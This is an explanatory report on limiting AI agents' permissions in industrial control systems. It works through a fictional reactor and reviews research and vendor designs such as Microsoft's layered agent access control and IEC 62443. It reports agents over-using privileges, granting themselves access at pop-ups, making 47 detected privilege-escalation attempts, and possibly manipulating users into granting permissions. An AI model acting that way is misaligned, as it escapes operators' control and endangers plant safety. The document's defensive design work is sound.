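The largest of these studies on individual decisions is *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* by Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025). They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether phone apps should get access to things like the camera or location. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 then made the same decisions, first without information about the user and then with a short statement of the user's privacy preferences.

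Kumar and colleagues tested policy mining on two invented companies, each with nine hand-written rules. Each company's log had 2,000 permitted and 600 denied requests, and the researchers held back a fifth of the requests for testing. Claude Opus 5 proposed rules after seeing part of the log, and a conventional algorithm proposed others. Software discarded any rule that would have allowed a request the log showed as denied, then built a small policy from the remaining rules.

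| Test | Granted too much | Granted too little |
|---|---|---|
| Phone permissions: GPT-4o, without preferences | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| Phone permissions: GPT-4o, with preferences | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Phone permissions: Mistral Medium 3, without preferences | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Phone permissions: Mistral Medium 3, with preferences | 6.4% | 23.7% |
| Policy mining: Claude Opus 5 plus conventional algorithm, IT company | 1.3% | 0.2% |
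| Policy mining: Claude Opus 5 plus conventional algorithm, financial company | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The phone figures are shares of all decisions, while the mining figures are the share of denied requests that the new policy allowed and the share of permitted requests that it refused.

The phone users' choices were also an imperfect standard for evaluating the models. On six requests that the researchers judged clearly unnecessary, users denied access only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. Some models granted access because a justification sounded plausible. When GPT-4o was stricter than a user who had chosen "allow", the user agreed with the model on reflection about 60% of the time. So some decisions that seemed to grant too little access were probably better than the users' own.

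The low error rates in policy mining depend heavily on the filter. In the first round, 53% of Claude's proposed rules would have allowed something the log showed as denied, and after feedback 27% still did. The filter also needs logged denials, which the reactor's controller doesn't produce. Policy mining also works better when the data has meaningful names. In one test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names with codes, and the share of the original rules that Claude recovered fell from 100% to 33%. Many older PLCs identify data by memory addresses such as N7:14, so a model might do worse with their logs. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) tested Gemini and ChatGPT and found that accuracy and precision fell as the number of users and objects grew. Lower precision means that a larger share of the access granted was wrong.

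Written policy can be hard to turn into enforceable rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave Claude 372 written access rules to convert into code. With a single prompt, Claude produced fully correct code for 15.3% of them, and in most of the failures it returned no code. Splitting the work into steps with automatic checks raised the success rate to 50.3%. Code counted as correct if it passed technical checks and automatically generated tests, which can miss misreadings of the original rule.

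When the single prompt did produce code, some of it granted too much access. Three of five rules that limited people to their own records lost that limit, and four of nine rules that applied only to items with a particular status, such as "pending", lost the status condition. Five of eight prohibitions had no working rule to enforce them. The samples are tiny, but such errors would matter in a plant. If the rule "the operator may enter up to 180 °C while the supervisor is on site" lost its condition about the supervisor, the operator could enter 180 °C with no supervisor there.

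Vague instructions make this worse. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4, a much older model, write cloud policies from 47 loose descriptions. Most of its policies allowed some requests that the reference policy refused and refused some that the reference allowed, and a manual check found them too broad. More precise, structured descriptions gave better results in most cases. When GPT-4 worked from explicit lists of requests to allow or deny, its policies classified 83.82% of requests correctly on average, although the paper doesn't separate errors that gave too much access from those that gave too little. The reference policies were themselves questionable, since 40 of the 47 came from forum users seeking feedback or help with them.

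### When a system asks for more access for itself

An AI agent might try to set a temperature to 184 °C, get an error because its account is limited to 180 °C, and ask the operator to raise the limit. The agent may have no information about why the limit exists or who may change it. The operator can't authorise 184 °C, but if the software treats a click on "Allow" as a grant, the operator's click will still widen the agent's access, and the agent could set 184 °C again the next day.

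Tests outside industrial settings suggest that agents often use more access than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools that agents call with the minimum needed for each request. For example, an agent might retrieve card details or transaction history that the request didn't require. Unnecessary calls were widespread across 720 test cases, seven models and more than 90,000 runs. Exact lists of permitted tools reduced them substantially without lowering task completion, but someone has to know in advance which tools a task needs.

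In *FORTIS* (2026), models sometimes chose a tool that covered many items when they could have used a narrower tool several times. An agent that needs to adjust three reactors might similarly ask for access to the whole plant. Using a more powerful tool can be reasonable if the weaker one doesn't work, so *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests eleven models on tasks where the weaker tools are always enough.

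*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports that agents operating phones granted too much access at ordinary permission pop-ups, with large differences between models. An agent working through an engineer's screen could similarly grant itself too much access when a pop-up appears, so a click in that session shouldn't count as the engineer's approval.

Before an agent asks for more access, it should look for a way to do the task with the access it has. Zhou and Zhang describe this as searching for a plan π that meets the required quality and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the agent already has. For example, if the goal is to finish the batch by six in the morning, holding the reactor at 179 °C for longer might work as well as 184 °C. If no such plan exists, the agent can propose a limited extension of its access,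 suggest a less ambitious result or ask for clarification.

This also makes a request easier to judge, because presenting only the 184 °C plan makes the extra access look essential. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. Even an honest request can mislead someone who doesn't know the process. The reactor agent's request should therefore go, along with the 179 °C plan, to a person who understands the reaction and has authority over the agent's account.

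## Limiting a system to the rights of the person it acts for

One way to stop an automated system from exceeding its user's authority is to check each action against the user's limits as well as the system's own. A third check can cover the limits of the current task. The system's effective access is then the set of actions that pass all three checks:

E = U ∩ S ∩ T

U contains the actions the user has authority to take, S contains the actions the plant lets the system take on behalf of any user, and T contains the actions that fit the task. Their intersection, E, contains only the actions in all three sets.

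Suppose an engineer has narrowed the reactor system's permission from 0–250 °C to 160–178 °C. The operator, who may enter 150 to 180 °C, asks the system to improve the current batch's yield while staying within 5 degrees of the present setpoint, 174 °C. The task therefore allows 169 to 179 °C. The intersection runs from the highest of the three lower limits to the lowest of the three upper limits:

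- Lower limit: max(150, 160, 169) = 169 °C
- Upper limit: min(180, 178, 179) = 178 °C

The system can write any setpoint from 169 to 178 °C. The result can change with the person making the request.

| Person the system acts for | That person's range | Effective access |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 150 to 180 °C | 169 to 178 °C |
| Shift supervisor | 150 to 185 °C | 169 to 178 °C |
| Trainee with a narrower range | 172 to 176 °C | 172 to 176 °C |
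| Maintenance planner | None | None |

The system's own limit is 178 °C for every user, so the supervisor's extra five degrees make no difference here. The supervisor can still enter 184 °C by hand.

The software has to set the task's permitted range once, when the task begins. If it recalculated "within 5 degrees of the present value" after every change, the system could go from 174 to 169, then to 164 and then to 160 °C, and each step would be allowed.

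Office and cloud software already uses a version of this rule based on the permissions of the application and the user, but not on the task. In an example from Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an application has permission to update every employee's profile, but someone who runs it can update only the profiles that they are allowed to change. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* states that such an application "can never have more privileges than the signed-in user".

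Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a version of this limit for AI agents with three conditions. A user with access to a resource must have delegated authority to the agent, the delegation must cover that resource, and the agent must be working in a setting where the access is allowed. In their example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the agent has an active session in the engineering department's files. The agent can open an engineering folder that Bob may view. It loses access when the hour ends or the session leaves that department, although Bob keeps his. Ibrahim and Li tested the scheme's speed on large artificial sets of permissions, so they offer no evidence about how well it works in an organisation.

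### Identifying both the user and the system

To limit a system to the permissions it shares with its user, the control software must identify both. If an agent works inside an operator's login, the software can identify only the operator, so it can't apply a tighter limit to the agent. With an ordinary service account, the software can identify the system but not the person who made the request.

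Delegation avoids both problems by naming the two parties separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends credentials that identify both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. The reactor's log could then record that the AI system wrote 176 °C on behalf of a particular operator.

Some industrial software has some of the features needed to limit a system to the rights of the person it acts for. In OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices and software, a server identifies each client by its user and its application, then gives it roles that carry permissions, according to the OPC Foundation's *Role Model*. Rockwell Automation's *Security Settings-Effective Permissions* describes a screen that shows the permissions in effect for a user and for a computer.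 A product may use both the user's identity and that of the application or computer without requiring both to allow an action, so an engineer would need to check how the product combines them.

Plant software may also check too little about the command. ICONICS's *Security Privileges for Users and Groups* describes control-room software that checks whether the people logged in may write to a data point before sending a value to it. The software identifies the data point by name. A check on the name alone can stop someone from changing the reactor's temperature setpoint, but it can't allow 175 °C and block 190 °C.

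Some agents that act for users don't follow the intersection rule. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a commercial agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent uses its own account's permission if it has the one it needs. Otherwise, it requests the use of an administrator's permissions for that operation. Its permissions are therefore closer to a union of its own and any that an administrator lends it.

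In one workflow that Microsoft describes for this product, an engineer who can't approve actions asks for a repair, an administrator approves it, and the agent carries it out using its own account. The agent may therefore make a change that the engineer had no permission to make. The main safeguard is the administrator's judgement, which could be adequate, rather than an automatic limit.

### Microsoft's design for cloud network operations

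*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the intersection rule in use. It covers another Microsoft system and describes how the company controls AI agents that help run the network connecting hundreds of data centres. More than 20 specialised agents use over 30 tools and services, alongside 123 active human users.

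Each agent request carries a combined identity with three parts: a token from the person who started or delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and information about the task, such as the network fault that prompted it and any time limit. The token sets an upper limit on what the agent can do. The three parts correspond closely to U, S and T.

The permissions have five layers, from access to the whole platform down to the circumstances of one request. The right-hand column below shows how a plant might apply each layer to the fictional reactor.

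| Layer | Example at Microsoft | Possible equivalent for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The account must belong to a security group | The account must belong to the plant's group for AI systems |
| Tool | An agent may use the network map but not the tool that reaches devices | The system may use the setpoint software but not the PLC programming software |
| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration | It may write the temperature setpoint but not the tuning values |
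| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod" | It may not write a value outside 160 to 178 °C |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident and on at most ten devices | It may act only during this batch and between 169 and 179 °C |

The software first checks that the user's token is current and the agent's identity is valid. It then checks the request against each layer in the order shown, and can refuse it at any of them. A request from the reactor's system to change a tuning value would fail at the function layer. A request for 182 °C would pass that layer but fail at the next because of the value. When Microsoft's software refuses a request, it returns the most specific reason it can without revealing how the rest of the permissions are set up.

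Anything the policy doesn't mention is forbidden, and an agent's language model is told only about the tools on that agent's list. This mattered because agents regularly tried to use tools outside their lists after the model had invented capabilities the agents didn't have.

The team that runs each tool also writes its policy in a file, and a reviewer must approve any change to the file before it takes effect. After Microsoft moved to this arrangement from a central policy team, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. A plant could let process engineers write the limits for their reactor, since they know why 178 °C is the maximum. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the team running a tool knows enough about security to write a correct policy.

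### Handing changes to pre-written workflows

Microsoft's agents can read information about the core platform and its network devices, but they can't write to either. When an agent works out how to fix a fault, it passes the job to a playbook, a workflow whose steps engineers have written, reviewed and tested in advance. Microsoft has more than 60 playbooks, which can hold limited write permissions that the agents can't. Agents also can't start the approval process for production changes that need approval from several people.

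For the reactor, engineers might write a playbook that raises the temperature by two degrees over 20 minutes and stops if the coolant flow drops. The AI system could decide when to request it, but it couldn't skip the coolant check or change the steps. Engineers could test the playbook before the plant used it, which is much easier than testing every sequence of commands an AI model might produce.

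This restriction prevents the system from carrying out a repair nobody has written a playbook for. A reviewed playbook can also be wrong for the situation. For example, raising the temperature by two degrees may be safe on most nights but dangerous when unreacted material has built up.

Microsoft's playbooks run under a system identity, and the paper doesn't explain how a playbook enforces the limits of the person who asked for the work. If a playbook checks only that the AI system may start it, a technician with no authority over the reactor could change the reactor's setpoints through the AI system, which is known as a confused deputy problem. The user's limits have to be passed along with the request to the software that writes the setpoint.

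### Eight months of results

Over eight months of use, Microsoft detected 47 attempts by agents to gain higher privileges and blocked all of them. It recorded no unauthorised writes. The controls wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and the checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

These figures are encouraging for a working system, but the 47 attempts are only those that Microsoft detected, so any that succeeded unnoticed are missing. Even if the 47 were a random sample of all attempts, the fact that none of them succeeded would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

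"No unauthorised writes" is also a narrower result than it sounds. The design denies agents every write to the core platform and network devices, so for the most dangerous operations the result means only that the block worked. It isn't evidence of whether agents would make good changes if allowed to. And if a policy was too permissive, the software would have counted any write the policy allowed as authorised.

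Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should look for excess permissions that nobody has used yet, as well as for attempts to break the rules. Microsoft's paper reports no measure of unused excess permissions, so by its standard a reactor system that could write 250 °C but never tried to would have a perfect record.

The paper doesn't make the amount of activity clear. Its abstract refers to "thousands of operations daily", while a table of results gives 450 daily agent operations. The larger figure covers playbooks as well as agents, which might explain the difference if each playbook run involves many operations. The paper counts 1,474 playbook runs and 3,558 agent messages, but it doesn't state how many operations each one produced. The 450 figure is safer to use for the agents.

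If the software wrongly refuses 0.3% of 450 operations a day, that is a little over one a day. This is probably tolerable in a network where an engineer can try again. In a plant, it would depend on which operation the software refused, since blocking a request to reduce the feed to an overheating reactor could be worse than blocking hundreds of requests for data.

The setting also differs in how faults can be fixed. A network fault can cut off millions of users, but restoring a router's old configuration often restores the service, whereas a chemical reactor has no such remedy. Microsoft's results are good evidence that software can quickly apply layered limits to AI agents in a large organisation, but much weaker evidence about the safety of a chemical plant.

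### Arranging permissions as a tree

At Microsoft, each tool has its own policy, whereas *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) organises permissions by resource, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it. AC4A is a prototype for agents that use online services and web pages. Each application arranges its resources as a tree, so a calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026.

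When an agent makes a request, the application lists the permissions the request requires. AC4A subtracts those the agent has and allows the request only if none remain. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read June appointments could do so, but AC4A blocked it from reading July appointments or adding an event in June. The same permissions worked whether the agent called the calendar software directly or used its web page, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts before the agent could see them.

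A plant's tree might run from the site to the reactor and then to its temperature setpoint. The optimiser would then have the same limit whether it worked through an operator screen or a direct connection, as long as both went through the checking software.

The tree can also make it easy to grant too much. In AC4A, permission for one level covers everything below it, including items that a developer adds later. If the tree placed tuning values and protection thresholds under "reactor", an optimiser with permission to write to "reactor" could write those as well. A safer grant would cover only the temperature setpoint.

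Numerical conditions are awkward to express in AC4A. Sharma and Grossman explain that allowing only purchases under 200 dollars would require a separate resource type for such purchases. However, AC4A can treat an interval as a resource, as it does with periods of time in a calendar. A plant could try the same with temperatures and grant permission to write values from 169 to 178 °C.

An engineer using AC4A needs to calculate the range of temperatures that the operator's, the system's and the task's ranges all allow, and enter only that range as a grant. AC4A adds an agent's grants together, so if the engineer entered the three ranges separately, a request for 152 °C would wrongly pass because the operator's range covers it.

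Permissions in AC4A also last until someone removes them, so the grant for tonight's batch would still work tomorrow. The evidence for the prototype is two case studies, a game of noughts and crosses and a flight booking. They show that the checks can work, but Sharma and Grossman don't report how often the checks fail or how long it takes to describe a large application correctly. AC4A relies on that description to decide which permissions to check. If the description lists only the temperature for a command that also changes the feed, AC4A will check only the permission for the temperature.

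### When no user is present

The intersection rule needs a user. If the reactor's operator signs out and the system has nobody else to act for, U is empty and the system can't write anything. That may be acceptable for an optimiser, since the ordinary controller will keep holding the last setpoint, but it is less acceptable if the system was halfway through changing both the feed and the cooling.

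The design by Malik and colleagues requires the person delegating authority to have an active session, which they list as a limitation because faults also occur after hours. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes AI agents that resolve more than 90% of well-understood network faults without human intervention. Both accounts can be true if someone stays signed in without taking part, but then an active session is poor evidence that anyone is supervising the agents.

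Plants usually have someone on duty all night, so the problem is more often identifying that person than finding no one there. Where operators share a login that stays open for weeks, there is always an active session, but it doesn't show who is working. Letting the system fall back on its own account is simple, but it removes the user's limits at night, when the fewest people are around to notice a mistake.

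It might be better for the supervisor to delegate the 169–178 °C range before going home, with the permission expiring at six in the morning. The software should still apply the limits of whoever is in charge at the time of each change. If the trainee took over at ten, the range would shrink to 172–176 °C. For an action outside the delegated range, the system could send a request to an absent supervisor's phone and do other work in the meantime. South describes an existing login standard that supports this.

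### Chains of agents

An AI agent may pass part of its work to another agent. The intersection rule extends to this case by adding the second agent's limits:

E = U ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ T

If the second agent's account can write 170 to 190 °C, the two agents together have effective access to 170–178 °C when they act for the operator, provided that the software checking the second agent's commands also applies the limits of everyone earlier in the chain. If the software applies only the second agent's limits, the upper limit becomes 190 °C.

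Ibrahim and Li require every chain to start with a user who has access to the resource, and they let an organisation cap the number of handovers. They leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower permission. Defining this is easy for temperatures but harder for a choice between "adjust the cooling" and "adjust the feed", because neither is narrower than the other.

South describes two ways to narrow permissions along a chain of agents. An agent can ask a central server for a more limited credential to give to the next agent, which makes the credential easier to cancel but adds a delay. Alternatively, some credentials let an agent make a more limited copy without contacting the server. This would suit a plant with few network connections between its levels, but cancelling the original may not promptly cancel the copies. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can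 be used, so a late cancellation does less damage.

Checking each agent separately can't enforce a limit on a total. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two other agents. Each of them may buy one, so together they buy two. In the plant, a task might allow 100 kg of extra feed, and two agents with that same limit could add 200 kg. To prevent this, the plant needs a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the 100 kg before it acts.

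Agents also influence each other through what they write. An agent that summarises maintenance notes may have no permission to change anything, but a false instruction in its summary could lead another agent to choose a different setpoint. The second agent's limits would still keep the setpoint within 169–178 °C, but the agent could choose the wrong temperature within that range. Malik and colleagues count this kind of trust between agents among the problems they haven't fully solved.

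### Limits that depend on what a command means

Microsoft's software checks the values in a request by comparing them with text patterns. This works for a name that begins with "prod", but the paper acknowledges that patterns can't express every limit that depends on meaning. A pattern that accepts the whole numbers from 169 to 178 would reject 175.5, an acceptable setpoint. It would also accept 170 on a controller that uses Fahrenheit, even though 170 °F is about 77 °C.

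A numerical check with the correct units would fix both errors, but it would still treat 176 °C the same whether the coolant is flowing normally, when that temperature is safe, or the flow is falling, when it is unsafe. To distinguish these cases, T has to depend on the state of the process, so that the permitted range narrows or disappears when the coolant flow drops. South gives the hypothetical example of an agent running a city's water network, which might have to keep reservoirs between two levels, never exceed a certain pressure, and pass decisions outside those limits to a human operator. In a real network, engineers would have to work out which combinations of levels, pressures and valve positions are safe.

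*PLCBench* (2026) suggests a similar precaution. In its experiments on laboratory controllers, AI agents that could read a controller's data could nearly always write to it too. The paper proposes limiting writes based on the value being written and the controller's operating mode, but it did not test this.

A correct limit can also get lost when one program passes it to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential properly but would still let the agent send anything to anyone. The reactor could have the same problem if the access software calculated a limit of 169–178 °C and then gave the AI system a credential for "write temperature setpoint". The controller accepts 0 to 250 °C, so the calculated limit would have no effect. Either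 the credential must include the range, or another program must enforce it before the command reaches the controller.

### When the user's own rights are too broad

In the formula, U is the user's authority, but software can usually check only the account's permissions. If the operator's account can write any value from 0 to 250 °C, the software will use that range for U.

In the reactor example this would do no harm tonight, because the system's and the task's limits still give 169–178 °C. It becomes dangerous when a plant gives an AI agent its user's permissions and adds no other limits, since the agent's effective access would then be 0 to 250 °C. Amazon's cloud outage of December 2025 followed this pattern.

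When several people share an agent, it is harder to decide whose rights it should use. South imagines a finance chief's agent answering questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because its owner can, and it may reveal salaries to people who aren't allowed to see them. No widely used standard handles this well. One cautious approach is to let the agent share only information that everyone in the chat is allowed to see, but this could leave it with very little to report.

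In a control room, the operator and the supervisor might both give instructions to the same agent. When one of them asks for a change to the reactor, the agent should apply that person's limits, so it must keep track of who made each request. If the supervisor asks for a plan and the operator later types "go ahead", the operator's limits should apply to carrying it out, unless the supervisor has separately approved the setpoint in the plan.

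## Human approval before new access is given

An AI system controlling a reactor can change the temperature setpoint but not the feed rate. A process engineer wants to try a faster feed during Thursday night's batch, with the AI system adjusting the rate as the reaction proceeds. The system's account needs a new permission for this, and someone other than the engineer should decide whether to grant it.

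### One request from start to finish

The engineer starts by stating why the AI system needs the new access. "The AI system needs feed control" is too vague to judge. It is more useful to explain that the new recipe requires small feed changes every few minutes, which the operator can't make by hand while watching two other reactors. An approver can question that, perhaps by asking whether the operator could set one fixed rate for the whole batch.

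The plant then gives the request a risk class, which determines who must approve it. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A slightly faster feed may do little harm on most nights, but nobody can take the extra material back out of the reactor, so this request belongs in a high class. The class should reflect everything the permission allows, so a permission to set any feed rate should be classified by the full range, even if the engineer plans to use only a small part of it.

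People have to do this classification, or at least write the rules for it. ASD's ACSC advises that a system's designers or operators, rather than the AI system, decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid human review by describing its own request as routine.

The approver here is the production manager, who has authority over the feed rate and didn't make the request. A system administrator will enter the permission in the software, but being able to enter it doesn't give the administrator authority to approve it. If a small plant doesn't have three suitable people on duty, one person could both approve and enter the permission, as long as that person isn't the engineer who requested it.

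The manager agrees to the following:

| Part of the request | Entry |
|---|---|
| Need | Frequent small feed changes for the trial recipe |
| Risk class | High, because nobody can remove added material |
| Requester and approver | Process engineer; production manager |
| Scope | The AI system may write this reactor's feed rate, from 400 to 430 kg an hour |
| Condition | Coolant flow is normal |
| Time limit | Thursday 22:00 to Friday 06:00 |
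| Review | The following Monday |

The administrator creates the grant with an end time that the software enforces, so nobody has to remember to remove it. The log should record the grant and each later change to the feed. IEC 62443 is the main family of international security standards for industrial control systems. Its part on individual products, ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), requires them to log access-control events and configuration changes with details such as the time, the source and the result. The required details don't include the approver's name or the reason for a change, so the plant needs to keep those in the request record and link that record to the log.

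The AI system shouldn't be able to edit this evidence. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and CISA suggests sending records of privileged sessions out of the plant's network over a connection that can't be used to control anything inside it.

On Friday morning the administrator checks that the permission is gone. On Monday the manager and the engineer review how the system used it. If the feed never went above 415 kg an hour, the next request can be narrower. They should also review anything the software blocked, such as an attempt to write 440, because it may indicate a problem with the recipe or the AI system.

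### When access ends before the job does

The trial batch might run late. If the software removes the permission at six while the feed is at 430 kg an hour, the controller will keep feeding at that rate and the AI system won't be able to reduce it. An expiry time that is sensible for file access could therefore leave a reactor in a bad state.

The plant could require the system to return the feed to 400 by 05:45 and alert the operator if it fails. The permission to raise the feed could also expire before the permission to lower it. The manager may extend the deadline, but the AI system shouldn't be able to. ASD's ACSC advises prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. It also advises against letting them start unapproved delegations to other agents without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

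### Approving access or approving one action

The production manager has approved access, so between ten and six the AI system can change the feed any number of times within the range without confirmation of each change. An approval for a single action would cover one write, such as setting the feed to 415 kg an hour, and the next write would need a new approval.

Having a person approve each action works well for steps that are rare or hard to undo. ASD's ACSC gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. It would work poorly for the trial batch because the operator might face a hundred requests in one night, and the feed would lag behind the reaction whenever the operator was busy.

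Approving access avoids those interruptions but requires more foresight. The manager has to consider every sequence of changes the permission allows, such as swinging the feed between 400 and 430 every minute, which might be unacceptable even though each value is fine. Limiting how fast the feed can change would address this better than asking the operator to confirm each value.

Some work needs approval both for access and for each operation. For example, an engineer could give the AI system permission to request a pre-written workflow, and the operator could confirm each run. Malik and colleagues describe a similar separation in Microsoft's cloud network, where elevated access lasts at most eight hours and an approval by several people covers a single operation. The approval screen should make clear which kind of approval the person is giving, because an operator who clicks "approve" beside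 415 kg an hour may not intend to allow the same write tomorrow.

### Raising the operator's limit for four hours

On another night the AI system recommends 184 °C. The supervisor agrees, but will be at the other end of the site for most of the shift and would rather let the operator decide when to make the change. At ten, the supervisor raises the operator's limit from 180 to 185 °C for four hours.

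This is a supervisor override, which temporarily extends what a user may do. ISA's component standard requires more secure products to support overrides that last for a set time or a set sequence of events, so the supervisor could also have made this one last until the batch ended. The override lets the operator respond to unusual conditions without logging out and back in as someone more senior. The log therefore shows the operator's own name, which it wouldn't if the supervisor had left a password for the operator to use.

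| | Before the override | During the override |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, by hand | 150 to 180 °C | 150 to 185 °C |
| AI system's own limit | 160 to 178 °C | 160 to 178 °C |
| Current task | 169 to 179 °C | 169 to 179 °C |
| AI system acting for the operator | 169 to 178 °C | 169 to 178 °C |

The supervisor has extended the operator's authority, so the operator may now enter 184 °C by hand. If the operator asks the AI system to enter it, the software will reject the request, because the upper limit is then the lowest of 185, 178 and 179 °C. The AI system would need a separate approval to go above 178 °C.

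That protection depends on the AI system having its own limit. If the plant had given the system the operator's permissions and no other limits, the override would also have let the system write 185 °C. A supervisor who meant to rely on the operator's judgement would have accidentally extended the system's access.

Putting the operator in the supervisor role for four hours would also grant too much access, possibly including the power to override other people's limits. It is safer to change only the operator's temperature limit, and to stop supervisors from granting a limit above 185 °C, the highest temperature they may enter themselves.

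When an override ends, the operator can no longer enter values outside the normal limit, but a value already entered stays in place. If the limit returns to 180 °C at 2 a.m., a setpoint of 184 °C remains until someone changes it. The supervisor should therefore decide at the start of the override whether the batch may finish at 184 °C or the operator must lower the setpoint before 2 a.m.

### Permanent changes

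An override is suitable for a single shift, but a permanent change to the operator's limit, the AI system's range or the control logic should go through the plant's management of change process. In the United States, the federal process-safety rule requires plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for this. Before making a change, the plant must consider the technical basis for it, its effects on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

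New access for software can go unreviewed under a procedure for reviewing plant changes because no pipe, chemical or line of control logic has changed. But if an AI system starts choosing the feed rate, the operator's job changes, and so does how the plant catches a bad feed rate. It therefore makes sense to review the new permission as a change to operating procedures.

The AI system can also change while its permissions stay the same. The production manager approved feed control for the version the plant tested, but the vendor might replace the model a week later. ASD's ACSC recommends requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This check would reveal the replacement, but engineers would still have to test whether the new version controls the feed as well as the old one.

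To avoid a full review during a shift, a plant can review the rules for overrides in advance. For example, engineers might agree that a supervisor may raise an operator's limit to 185 °C for up to four hours when the coolant system is working normally. The supervisor can then act alone within those rules.

CISA recommends requiring a second proof of identity besides a password (multifactor authentication) for changes to the logic or built-in software of critical systems. It notes that physical access is a common second factor in operational technology. For example, an engineer may have to turn a key at the controller, which a remote AI agent can't do.

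### Temporary access from outside the plant

CISA reports that plant operators often limit equipment vendors' remote connections to agreed maintenance windows. They do this with just-in-time access, which gives a person or program privileged access only when needed and for a limited period. The vendor connects through a jump host, a closely guarded computer that serves as the only entry point for remote access. It can require multifactor authentication, limit the hours of access and record the session.

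An AI system that runs in a vendor's cloud needs a similar route to send anything to the plant. IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the series that covers whole control systems, includes an enhancement that lets the control system deny access requests from untrusted networks unless someone in an assigned role approves them. This approval covers only the connection, so the AI system's permissions must limit what it may do once connected.

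An optimiser that runs all day can't wait for a new approval every few minutes. It could have narrow permanent access for its ordinary work and get riskier permissions, such as the feed permission, for one job at a time. CISA advises security teams to treat any account as privileged if it could compromise the plant's safety or integrity. The optimiser's account would qualify, even if the vendor's installation manual describes it as an ordinary user.

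### Emergency access

If a reactor's coolant pump fails, the operator may have to cut the feed within seconds, but ordinary office software might lock the operator out after several mistyped passwords. ISA warns against automatic lockouts at operator workstations where emergencies need an immediate response, and says login requirements must not hamper local emergency actions.

IEC 62443-3-3 applies the same principle to security measures in general. According to the synopsis in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), these measures shouldn't have the potential to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. Measures designed for office IT often have that potential.

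The simplest solution is to keep certain actions outside the login system. A plant can install a hard-wired stop button, or leave one "cut feed" control active on a locked screen. A locked door can limit who reaches either one, as the Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* suggests for operator screens and similar equipment. Anyone in the control room could still trigger a stop, but an unnecessary stop is usually a smaller problem than an operator being unable to stop the feed.

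Engineers need to choose these actions in advance. Cutting the feed is probably a good candidate, but dropping the setpoint to 130 °C isn't, because of the risk from unreacted material.

Less predictable emergencies may need one of the short-lived break-glass accounts that CISA suggests. An on-call engineer might use one to change a tuning value after the plant's central login server has failed, so the account must work without that server. ISA asks designers to consider what happens to a product when the central system that manages its accounts becomes unavailable. After the emergency, the plant should change the password and review everything the engineer did.

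AI agents shouldn't have break-glass accounts. An agent that could declare an emergency could decide when to drop its normal limits, and a false sensor reading or a planted instruction might be enough to make it do so. Plant staff could still approve a narrow emergency action beforehand, such as letting the AI system reduce the feed when the coolant flow falls. The safety instrumented system would still carry out any shutdown.

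### What IEC 62443 requires at each security level

IEC 62443 has four security levels, which protect against increasingly capable attackers. For enforcing permissions, level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attempts by people with few resources and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 protect against attackers who use sophisticated methods and know industrial systems, with more resources and motivation at level 4.

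The table shows the lowest level at which ISA's component standard requires each feature. IEC 62443-3-3 uses the same levels for the corresponding features of a whole control system, from enforcing permissions to dual approval.

| Feature | First required at |
|---|---|
| Enforcing the permissions of users the product has identified | Level 1 |
| Identifying software and devices as well as people | Level 2 |
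| Enforcing permissions and least privilege for all users, including software | Level 2 |
| Identifying each program or device uniquely | Level 3 |
| Supervisor override | Level 3 |
| Dual approval for actions with a serious effect on the process | Level 4 |
| Establishing whether a particular program took a particular action | Level 4 |

At level 1, a product has to identify the people who use it but not the programs. If it can't tell the reactor's AI system from any other program, it can't hold that system to 178 °C. This gap is awkward because level 1 is supposed to prevent accidental misuse, such as a mistake by an optimiser. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) argues for level 2 as the starting point for off-the-shelf components. The table supports that view for a plant that gives software its own permissions.

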